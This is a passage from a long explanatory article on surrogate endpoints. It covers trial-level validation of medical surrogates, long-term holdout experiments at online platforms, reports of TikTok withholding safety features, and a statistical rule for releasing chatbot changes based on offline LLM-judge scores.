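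Bujkiewicz and colleagues add a direct check on the predictions. They hide the final outcome of one trial, predict it from that trial's surrogates and from the other trials, and see whether the real result falls inside the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial. In their multiple sclerosis example, they use relapses and brain lesions on scans to predict worsening disability.

A surrogate that passes these tests can later become unreliable. Progression-free survival was an excellent surrogate in advanced colorectal cancer when patients had few other drugs available, and Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 from 10 trials of that period. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, R² was 0.46. Once doctors had more drugs to offer after a tumour grew, the first treatment had less influence on how long patients lived.

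Doctors may also change the treatment because of the surrogate. If a scan shows that a drug is not working, the doctor may switch to a stronger one, and patients in the worse-performing group may survive as long as those in the other group. The trial-level association can then disappear even if the surrogate lies on the causal path to survival. Older trials also may not show how drugs that work in a new way affect survival.

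### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² measures how good the predictions are in general, but a company with one new result has to decide whether that result is large enough to predict a benefit on the final outcome. In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts such a benefit with a stated level of confidence.

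Suppose past trials give the line

predicted effect on Y = 0.02 + 0.5 × effect on S

with a prediction error of 0.1. This is a standard error, and it includes both the scatter of trials around the line and the uncertainty about where the line lies. The lower end of a 95 percent prediction interval is 1.96 × 0.1, or 0.196, below the line. For that lower end to be above zero,

0.02 + 0.5 × effect on S > 0.196

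so the effect on S must exceed 0.176 / 0.5, or about 0.35.

A treatment that improves the surrogate by 0.2 has a predicted benefit of 0.12, but the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.32, so harm remains possible. With an improvement of 0.4, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.42. The calculation treats the new treatment's effect on the surrogate as known, but a new trial only estimates it, so a cautious team would want the whole confidence interval for that effect to lie above 0.35.

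A surrogate can be valid in principle but have a threshold too high to be useful. If most new treatments improve S by about 0.1, those treatments won't reach the threshold of 0.35. Better data can help, since halving the prediction error in this example would lower the threshold to 0.16. Only 19 of the 91 studies that Belin and colleagues reviewed reported a threshold.

### How many cancer surrogates pass

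Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care classifies surrogates by their trial-level correlation, r, which is the square root of R² when the relationship is positive. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a paper on prostate cancer drugs, gives the thresholds. The institute considers a surrogate reliable if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for r is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70 (an R² of 0.49). It classifies all other surrogates as uncertain.

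The German rule is a strict test. The R² of 0.85 for survival without relapse in HER2-positive breast cancer is among the better results in oncology, but its confidence interval starts at 0.67, so this surrogate counts as uncertain. Pathological complete response, the disappearance of breast cancer before surgery, clearly fails as a surrogate for survival without a later event such as relapse, because the confidence interval for its R² ends at 0.25.

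Most cancer surrogates do badly even under a looser rule that ignores the confidence intervals. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2015) collected 65 trial-level correlations between surrogates and overall survival. Of these, 15 (23 percent) were 0.85 or higher, and 34 (52 percent) were 0.7 or lower. *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Walia, Haslam and Prasad, 2022) cites a later review of 78 validation studies, 11 percent of which reported a high correlation.

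Walia and colleagues also reviewed the FDA's 15 validation studies. Only survival without relapse or similar events in newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia correlated strongly with overall survival, with a correlation of 0.93 across eight trials. Five studies compared only individual patients, so they could not show whether a treatment that improves the surrogate lengthens lives. Thirteen used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA, which may give too favourable a picture.

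Researchers sometimes declare a surrogate valid without adequate statistical evidence. Of the 91 studies of progression-free survival that Belin and colleagues reviewed, 47 concluded it was a good surrogate for overall survival. Only 24 of those 47 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 offered no adequate quantitative support. Many decisions rest on even less evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined cancer drug appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals explicitly reported a measure of association for only 6 of 37 possible surrogates.

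A valid surrogate can still get a weak result, because deaths are often too rare for a trial to measure the effect on them well. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated trials of cancer screening in which the number of advanced cancers was a valid surrogate for deaths. The trials detected an effect on advanced cancers 76 percent of the time and an effect on deaths only 37 percent. A real trial that finds fewer advanced cancers and no clear change in deaths is therefore weak evidence against the surrogate. This is a good reason to distinguish "invalid" from "uncertain", as the German rule does.

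### The surrogate index

Economists and technology companies often have several early measurements but no collection of past trials. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines the early measurements into one prediction of the long-run outcome. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from a new experiment and includes the treatment and the early measurements, but the experiment has not run long enough for the final outcome to be known. The second is older and includes the same early measurements and the final outcome, but it need not show who received the treatment.

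The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements and from background traits such as age.
2. Use the model to predict the final outcome of each person in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the untreated group from the average in the treated group.

Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will raise the graduation rate. In its old records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.3 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.2 percentage points higher. If smaller classes add 4 points in mathematics and 5 in reading, the predicted increase in the graduation rate is 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2, or 2.2 percentage points.

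If treatment in the experiment is assigned at random, the answer is right under two further assumptions. The surrogacy assumption is Prentice's main condition applied to the whole set of early measurements. It holds if, among people with the same early measurements and background traits, knowing who was treated does not help predict the final outcome. The comparability assumption is that people with the same early measurements and traits have the same distribution of final outcomes in both sets of data.

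Surrogacy is more believable with several measurements than with one. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. In older data from informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advert gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index built on clicks alone would overestimate sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would help correct the prediction.

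Extra measurements help only if they detect what is going wrong. An index built from daily use alone, using the study app's records from before the reminders, would predict 3 points for daily users and none for the rest. It would then forecast a gain of 1.8 points from the reminders, which actually cause a loss of 0.6.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial of GAIN began in the late 1980s and followed people for nine years. In Riverside, 4,405 people were assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The researchers tried to predict this effect from Riverside's early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. For the older records, they used 13,725 people from three other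 places, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last. All figures are in percentage points, and the correct answer is 6.4.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

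The programme's large initial effect faded, so after a year and a half the simple method gave almost twice the true figure, while the index was nearly right. For earnings, the index predicted an effect of $239 per quarter and the simple method predicted $327, compared with a true effect of $249.

Because the full nine years of data existed, the researchers could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of early data, the surrogacy assumption held, since the programme's remaining effect was 0.4 percentage points, well within chance. The comparability assumption failed, since people in Riverside later had an employment rate about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early records, too large a gap to be chance. The prediction was still good, but nobody could have known that in advance. Neither assumption can be tested in a real application, because one set of data lacks the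 outcome and the other lacks the treatment.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. After three quarters the index was a third too low, and a company in 1990 would not have known to wait for six. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in past studies. GAIN was also a fairly easy case because early employment is closely related to later employment, whereas predicting a person's health from their clicks would be much harder.

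Surrogacy is especially doubtful when treatment continues after the early measurements end. A product change usually stays in place, so it can keep affecting people in ways that did not show in their first few weeks. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found signs that both assumptions fail in experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The researchers propose going back to the trial-level idea. Their method finds past experiments whose early effects resemble those of the new one, and fits a line that predicts long-run effects from early effects. It needs no data on individual users, but it does need many past experiments (DoorDash had 196) that ran long enough to show the later effects.

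### What trials now have to report

In 2024 a group of trial experts published two checklists for trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. Such trials make up between 17 and 78 percent of all trials, depending on the disease and the definition. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) covers the plan researchers write before a trial, and has nine items adapted from an existing checklist. A companion paper, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, covers the published results, and has nine adapted items and two new ones. Nearly 200 people from 30 countries, including patients, regulators and journal editors, rated the proposed items.

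The checklists respond to calls for trial teams to state that their main outcome is a surrogate, explain why they chose it and discuss its limitations. They do not prescribe a validation method, set how strong the evidence must be or require anyone to redesign a trial. They encourage teams to record the final outcome as well, even in a trial too small to give a clear answer about it, because later researchers can pool those results to test the surrogate. AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival* reports a similar view from speakers at a workshop on cancer trials, who said that trials should collect survival data even when an earlier measurement is the main outcome.

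Under one item, a team should tell participants that the trial uses a surrogate. Someone who volunteers for a cancer trial may assume that it will show whether the drug helps people live longer, when it will only show whether tumours grow more slowly. Manyara and colleagues searched published trial reports for an example of this explanation to participants and found none, so they worked with patient and public partners to adapt a passage from a published trial protocol.

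## Long-running holdouts at Facebook, YouTube, Google and Netflix

Online platforms should find it easier than drug companies to test a surrogate across many trials. A platform with more than ten million monthly users typically runs at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs hundreds of thousands. But most of these experiments end before the final outcome can be measured. To measure later effects, a company can release a change to everyone except a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, and keep comparing that group with other users for months or years.

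### How a holdout is built

Facebook has kept a group of users without adverts since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues describe how the company chooses them in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. When someone opens an account, a hash function converts the account's ID number into a value that is effectively random but always the same for that account. This value permanently determines whether the user will see adverts in the newsfeed. New users keep entering both groups in the same way, so the holdout continues to resemble the rest of Facebook's users.

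The holdout contains 0.5 percent of more than 3 billion users, or about 15 million people. Companies need large groups because most product changes have small effects. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment at the music service Pandora with about 1.8 million listeners in each test group and 18 million in the control group. Its standard errors imply that chance alone could make a test group differ from the control group by almost half a percent in hours listened. With a hundredth as many people in every group, that difference could be almost 5 percent, so a small company can detect only large effects.

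*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an account of an earlier industry workshop, distinguishes two uses of experiments. A launch test of one or two weeks helps a team decide whether to release a feature, and a comparison with a holdout over 6 to 12 months helps the company judge what the team has achieved. A few holdouts last much longer. In 2016 Twitter began keeping some users on a feed that showed posts in chronological order instead of by predicted interest. A 2022 paper found that these users had about 38 percent fewer impressions (single displays of a post) a day.

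A holdout group can be kept from receiving one change or every change a team makes in a given period. Suppose a team releases 20 changes in a year, and each appeared to raise daily use by 0.2 percent in its two-week test. The results add up to 4 percent, but daily use in a cumulative holdout, which received none of the 20, might be only 1.5 percent lower. Some gains may have faded, some changes may have had overlapping effects, and the team will have picked some changes whose test results were inflated by chance. The holdout would show that the 4 percent total was too high but not which changes were responsible, so one harmful change could go unnoticed among 19 good ones.

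Facebook's group without adverts began as part of a cumulative holdout. In slides on their study, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that Facebook's A/B testing system sets aside some users who receive none of the tested changes, and that on ad-funded platforms these users usually never see adverts.

### What can spoil the comparison

The treatment may change while the experiment is running. A company that tests a new design for a year will usually keep improving it, so the result after a year reflects a series of designs. A recommendation algorithm can change even if nobody edits it, because it learns from new clicks. Engineers can train a separate copy on the test group's data alone, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that the copy may not behave like the version the company later releases to everyone.

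Some people also stop using a service during a long experiment. In the Pandora experiment, the more adverts a group heard, the less it listened. About 40 percent of the fall in listening came from people who did not listen at all in the final month, 42 percent from people listening on fewer days, and 18 percent from people listening for less time each day. Measuring only those still using Pandora would have missed the first of these losses, so the researchers counted everyone who had used the free service during the experiment, recording zero hours for those who had left.

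Users in different groups can also affect each other. If one group sees more clickbait and shares it with friends in the other group, both groups see more of it and the difference between them shrinks. A change may affect people outside the comparison too. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments with chronological feeds measured the effects on people who viewed posts, but not on the people who wrote them. If every feed were chronological, people might write different posts.

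Finally, a holdout requires engineers to keep an old version of the product working, and the people in the holdout miss any real improvements. Pandora lacked the resources to include its website, so it varied the adverts only in its mobile apps, which accounted for about 80 percent of listening. Because of such drawbacks, companies tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes.

### Withholding a protection

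Some holdout groups go without a safety measure. Carville reported in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (August 2026) that TikTok had switched off a safeguard for 10 percent of its American users, about 15 million people. The safeguard was meant to break up streams of harmful videos. In a confidential 2023 document, the company described its decision as a balance between safety and measuring the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

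In January 2022, TikTok randomly selected a 16-year-old boy for the group. His account received thousands of videos about sadness, loneliness and suicide, and he died by suicide within a month. According to the company's document, TikTok's protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Comparing self-harm in the two groups might have shown what the safeguard would have prevented, which a single death cannot show, but the purpose described there was to measure the effect on use. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was deeply committed to users' safety and invested heavily in detecting and removing harmful content.

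New York State makes a related allegation in a lawsuit. It claims that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, versions of safety tools that did nothing (Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). One was "Algo Refresh", a button for resetting recommendations. If the allegation is true, these users had asked for help and believed they had received it. TikTok disputes the allegations, according to *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times, 2026).

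The argument for such experiments is the same as for a placebo group in medicine. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether a protection works. CAST showed how badly doctors can misjudge a widely trusted treatment, but it had an outside board that counted deaths and could stop the trial. Users in a platform's holdout usually don't know they are in one. Facebook does not tell even the people in its group without adverts, who have far less to lose than users denied a protection.

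Meta leaves a small sample of rule-breaking posts in place to measure the effect of removing others, but it acts on them within seven days and never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation. The time limit limits the risk to users, but it also prevents Meta from measuring harms that take months to develop.

### When early and late results had opposite signs

Facebook ranks posts mainly by how likely a user is to react to them, but it also uses quality scores to push some posts down. In its "minimal integrity holdout", the company randomly assigned a group of users to a feed with fewer of these scores. Removing the scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", low-quality sites that exist to show adverts, had the biggest effects. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4 percent. After two years, it was less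 active.

After a month, the quality scores appeared to reduce activity, so a team that cared only about activity would have had a reason to remove them. The long-run result is less well documented. Cunningham and colleagues take the early figure from a 2019 internal Facebook document and the later result from a 2023 book, and they don't say how large the eventual decline was. The scores and the rest of the ranking system may also have changed during those two years.

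YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5 percent less. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout that still had the old ranking. This figure also comes from a book, which quotes a YouTube executive. A likely explanation for both cases is that people click on sensational material when they see it but gradually expect less from a service that keeps showing it.

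Facebook found a similar delay when it sent some users only a few notifications. These users were more satisfied, but at first they spent less time on Facebook. Its data scientists suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually lead to more use, so they ran the experiment for a year. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reproduces their report that use slowly recovered until the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than the others. The satisfaction surveys had therefore predicted the direction of the long-run effect better than early use had. If the team had stopped after a few weeks, as it usually did, it would have recorded the change as a failure.

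In a test, Bing deliberately showed some users less relevant search results. Sigerson and colleagues quote the finding that these users put more effort into rewording their searches to finish the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A team that counted searches could have mistaken the extra effort for greater interest.

The experts at the 2026 workshop also expected reversals in games that press players to spend money, because revenue rises at first and then falls as players leave. Short tests of price changes can also mislead. At Airbnb, where guests may book months ahead, a higher price might lose an early booking but leave the room free for someone who books later and pays more. A short test would count only the lost booking, so Airbnb's pricing experiments typically last four months.

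### Advertising experiments that ran for months or years

More adverts bring in money immediately, but users may take a long time to react to them. In long experiments, Google found that people who saw more adverts in search results became less likely to click on them, an effect known as ad blindness. Its researchers described the change over time with a simple curve that rises steeply and then levels off. On mobile phones, the effects were still growing after many weeks.

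A curve of this kind makes it possible to calculate how much a short test will miss. If h is the time an effect takes to reach half its final size, then

effect after time t = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Social media ranking changes take around a month to show half of their final effect on daily active users. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a two-week test would detect about 28 percent of the final effect, and a two-month test 75 percent. A team could correct for this by multiplying its two-week result by about 3.6, but only if it already knew the halving time from longer experiments on similar changes.

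Pandora's experiment ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora scheduled three, four or six breaks an hour for nine groups, with an average of one, one and a half or two adverts in each break. It could not always sell enough adverts to fill the breaks, so the groups actually heard an average of between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour. In the final month, the group with the fewest adverts listened 1.8 percent more than the control group, and the group with the most listened 2.9 percent less.

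These differences took 12 to 15 months to stabilise. A 10 percent increase in adverts reduced listening by about 0.2 percent at first and 0.7 percent by the end. *Personalized Versioning* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023) describes a second experiment with more than seven million Pandora users, in which the effect on listening again took over a year to settle.

The effect at Pandora never changed sign, but a threefold change in size can reverse a decision. Suppose a company would accept a 0.5 percent loss of listening in return for the income from 10 percent more adverts. It would approve the increase after seeing a loss of 0.2 percent in the first month, but would have rejected it had it known the loss would reach 0.7 percent.

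In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Facebook's nine-year-old group without adverts to study how much users value Facebook, which an ordinary A/B test does not measure. They asked 53,083 users in 13 countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. Users knew that some of those who accepted would really be paid. The researchers could estimate the sum at which half the users would accept, both in the group without adverts and in the group that saw them.

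That sum was $31.95 for people without adverts and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with adverts spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook. Time spent and the value people place on a service may therefore respond differently to the same change, but the results are also consistent with value falling by 9.4 percent. That would be a fall of about $3.00, and the confidence interval includes falls of up to $3.06.

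The researchers checked whether adverts had driven people away before the survey. Median time on Facebook was more than 11 years in both groups and differed by only 11 days, so adverts do not seem to have driven away large numbers of people. More than half of the participants had therefore joined before the experiment started, and some of those without adverts may have seen a few early on. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study. Still, the study shows how researchers can use a long-running holdout to measure outcomes that nobody had in mind when the holdout began.

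### The case for trusting a two-week test

Published results from several companies support the workshop participants' view that sign reversals are rare. Google has reported that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same direction. Microsoft's researchers looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

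The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 200 tests that had compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. They asked whether the first 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as the full 63 days.

They used an autosurrogate, meaning the early values of the same measure whose long-run value they wanted. For each user they predicted average daily activity over 63 days from activity on each of the first 14:

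predicted 63-day average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

Y₁ is activity on day 1, Y₂ on day 2, and so on. The researchers estimated the weights (the βs) once from the same users' behaviour before the test and once from another test of a similar product, and the results were very similar. They then calculated the treatment effect as the difference between the groups' average predictions.

The 14-day and 63-day conclusions agreed about 95 percent of the time. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79 percent were also clear improvements at 63 days, and none were clearly worse. The prediction identified 65 percent of all the clear improvements.

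Missing a third of the improvements may be acceptable if tests are easy to run. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to find as many improvements as before, while the shorter schedule could allow up to four times as many tests. This is a strong argument for shorter tests at a company that makes thousands of small changes to its recommendations. The calculation leaves out the harm from mistaken launches, which is probably small for a film recommendation but might not be for medical advice.

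Workshop participants agreed that more complicated surrogates often do no better than an autosurrogate. Managers also find a simple measure easier to understand and lose trust in a prediction if nobody can explain why it changed. But an autosurrogate does not suit every outcome. A one-week test cannot measure monthly active users, and most travellers book too rarely for a short test to measure bookings reliably.

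A company with many past experiments can sometimes use them to find a better measure. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix combined several early measures into one and compared it with the existing measure on 123 past tests. The new measure would have led to better decisions, and Netflix adopted it.

### How far the evidence for short tests reaches

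The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the new versions had no clear effect at either time. A rule that called every result unclear would have agreed with the 63-day conclusion about 79 percent of the time. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The prediction showed no clear effect in about 86.5 percent of cases and the direct measurement in about 79 percent, so the two must have disagreed in at least about 7.5 percent of cases, more than the 5 percent implied by the reported agreement.

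The two measurements also overlapped, since the first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average. If a group happened to contain more keen viewers than the control group, both results would be too high. Predicting activity on days 15 to 63 would have been a harder test.

The Netflix tests provide no evidence about how often effects reverse after two months. Facebook's notification experiment took a year to show a benefit, and Pandora's effects were still growing after a year. The result of the minimal integrity holdout reversed sometime between one month and two years. A study that stopped at 63 days would have missed some of these changes.

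Microsoft's unsuccessful search for reversals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Microsoft counted only cases where the early and later effects were both statistically significant. A change that raises activity by 0.3 percent in the first month and lowers it by 0.3 percent a year later would be missed if either measurement were too imprecise to rule out chance.

Usual company practice makes reversals hard to discover. Teams drop a change that does badly in a short test, so they never learn whether it would have helped later. They release a successful change to everyone, which leaves no comparison group unless they keep a holdout. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that teams stop experiments with very bad early results, so the long experiments that remain contain much more evidence about changes that started well. As a result, even the workshop participants have rarely seen the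 later effects of a change that started badly.

Only a handful of reversals are known, from companies that run tens of thousands of experiments a year. Most of those experiments test small adjustments that probably never have a large effect. Reversals may therefore be rare among all product changes but fairly common among changes that lower quality to increase immediate use.

Pandora's data show how unreliable it can be to study records of past behaviour instead of running a long experiment. Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment and estimated the effect of adverts using only the 18 million people in the control group, who heard different numbers of adverts for ordinary reasons such as their age and where they lived.

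| Method | Estimated effect of one more advert an hour on hours listened |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing control-group listeners who heard more or fewer adverts | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Using differences in what advertisers would buy for each age group and region | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods gave worse answers. One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an advert, so people who listen all day run out of adverts. Heavy listeners therefore hear fewer adverts an hour, which makes adverts look more harmful than they are. The past records also suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more adverts increased them, presumably because some people paid to avoid adverts.

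The researchers were estimating the effects of adverts, not forecasting late results from early ones. But a surrogate index fitted to past user records depends on similar comparisons between people who differ in unknown ways, and it also needs the surrogacy and comparability assumptions. Participants in the workshop expected such indices to be biased, but two organisations had found that their indices usually led to the same decisions as the long-run results, although they had few long experiments to check them against.

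Fitting the index to past experiments is better, but as with pooled drug trials, chance errors that affect both the early and the late results can make a surrogate look better than it is. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly shuffling the group labels, which removes any real effect but still leaves a strong relationship between the two results. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. Both halves have the same real effect, but their chance errors are independent.

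Better statistics cannot reveal effects on outcomes that nobody measured. Netflix used earlier activity to predict later activity, and the later results at Facebook, YouTube and Bing also concerned how much people used the service. How much people use a service matters to them only to the extent that it reflects some benefit to them. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect well-being or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be small, or the experiments may be too small and too short. Facebook began a study of how people's well-being changes when they stop using the site, but halted it.

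The workshop's list of exceptions can help a company decide which changes to test in its few long experiments. Changes to quality scores, prices and pressure to spend deserve a long experiment more than a new button colour. Participants also expected autosurrogates to perform poorly for new products and for radical changes to existing ones. Radical changes could include replacing the model behind a chatbot, which may change every answer users receive.

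## A rule for releasing AI changes without a live experiment

Even a two-week experiment is slow for a team that writes new versions faster than it can test them. Spotify more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month after its engineers began working with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Many developers would therefore like to know when a good offline score is enough to release a change without a live test.

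In October 2026, Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify worked out what a company would need to know to release a change safely without a live experiment. The method is trial-level surrogacy, with product changes in place of drug trials. It treats each past change as a small trial with two results, the effect on the offline score and the effect on the online outcome. If offline gains have reliably gone with online gains, a large enough offline gain can justify a release.

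### Four kinds of validity

Developers usually check an AI judge by comparing its scores with human scores. Schultzberg distinguishes that check from three others that people easily confuse with it.

| Level | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Does the judge mark individual answers as people would? | Compare its marks with human marks |
| Cross-system | Does the evaluation rank different models as people do? | Compare benchmark scores with people's preferences |
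| Unit | Within one experiment, does the score account for the whole effect on the outcome? | Record score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial | Across many changes, do effects on the score predict effects online? | Compare offline and online results of past changes |

A release decision depends on the trial level, and good results at the other levels don't guarantee good results there. Suppose a judge's verdicts on whether a support chatbot's replies are correct always match those of human experts. A new version gives more correct replies and so scores higher, but it makes the service worse because the replies are so long that customers stop reading and ask for a human.

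The unit-level condition is Prentice's, which a company can't normally check here because the evaluation scores answers to stored questions, while the online outcome is measured on live customers. Meeting the condition would still not be enough. In an example that Schultzberg constructs, the score fully accounts for the outcome within every experiment, but raising the score helps users in half of the experiments and hurts them in the other half. A team that knew only the gain in score could not predict better than chance whether a change would help users.

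*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap in real data. On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels. But when the judge picked the best of four answers to each prompt, it achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

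### Recovering a relationship hidden by noise

In Schultzberg's customer-support example, which uses invented figures, the company has a log of 200 past changes to its chatbot. For each change, the log lists the effects on the judge's pass rate and on the resolution rate after seven days. The true effects on the pass rate predict the true effects on the resolution rate with an R² of 0.6.

The company would not see 0.6 in its log, because it has only estimates of those effects. The offline evaluation uses a limited number of questions and the A/B test uses a limited number of customers, so both estimates contain random error. This error makes the results of past changes look more spread out than they are.

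| | Judge's score | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance added by random error | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance in the company's log | 5 | 0.18 |

R² is the square of the covariance (a measure of how far the two effects rise and fall together) divided by the product of the two variances. Random error doesn't change the covariance on average, provided that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. That is plausible when one comes from stored questions and the other from live customers. The squared covariance is 0.216, so the log gives

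R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

The remedy is to subtract the error variances, which the company can work out from the standard errors it already reports:

R² = 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

A team that skipped this correction might have given up on a useful evaluation. The correction is less exact in practice because 200 changes are a small sample. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes with a true R² of 0.5 and as much random error as real variation. Uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and corrected ones about 0.53, but a corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17.

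### When to release, test or drop a change

Suppose the company now has a new version and knows only its offline result. If the true effects of past changes follow a bell curve (strictly, a bivariate normal distribution), the best prediction is

predicted effect on resolution = 0.05 + 0.093 × (offline gain − 0.5)

All figures are in percentage points. The average past change raised the score by 0.5 and resolution by 0.05. The slope is the covariance, 0.465, divided by the variance of the observed scores, 5. The difference between the true effect on resolution and the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.216.

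Suppose the company accepts at most a 10 percent risk that a change it releases fails to raise resolution. Under a normal distribution, the predicted effect on resolution must then be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. That requires an offline gain of at least 2.94 points, a minimum known in drug trials as the surrogate threshold effect. The same calculation in the other direction gives −3.02 points. A change with an offline result below that has at most a 10 percent chance of raising resolution.

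The company therefore releases a change if its offline gain is at least 2.94 points, drops it if the score falls by 3.02 points or more, and runs an A/B test on everything in between. Under this rule, it releases 14 percent of changes and drops 6 percent without a live test, and tests the other 80 percent or so. About 5 percent of the releases made without a test fail to help, half the permitted rate, because most have gains well above the threshold. On average, these releases raise resolution by 0.38 points.

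The savings depend heavily on how well the score predicts the outcome. With the same 10 percent limit on risk, Schultzberg's calculations give these results:

| True R² | Release at or above | Released | Dropped | Still needing a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which few cancer surrogates reach, more than half of all changes would still need a live experiment. A more precise offline evaluation also lowers the release threshold. With an R² of 0.6, halving the standard error of the offline result lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18. Adding questions to the evaluation usually costs much less than adding customers to an experiment, so improving precision is probably the easiest improvement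 to make.

The 10 percent limit applies to the chance of harm, not its size, so a release that lowers resolution by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that lowers it by five points.

### A judge that is less accurate on the new version

The errors in the offline score discussed so far are random, and more questions would reduce them. A judge can also make systematic errors. In Schultzberg's example, the judge passes 90 percent of good replies and 5 percent of bad ones. The old version gives good replies 63 percent of the time and the new version 65 percent, a real gain of 2 points.

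If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the pass rates are

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%

The measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.0. This does little damage, because the same judge will have shrunk every past gain by the same 15 percent, and the fitted line allows for it. But suppose the judge recognises only 87 percent of the new version's good replies, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar:

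new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The score has now fallen by 0.25 points even though the replies have improved. Asking more questions would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Language models are known to favour their own text, so this kind of error is a particular risk when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot.

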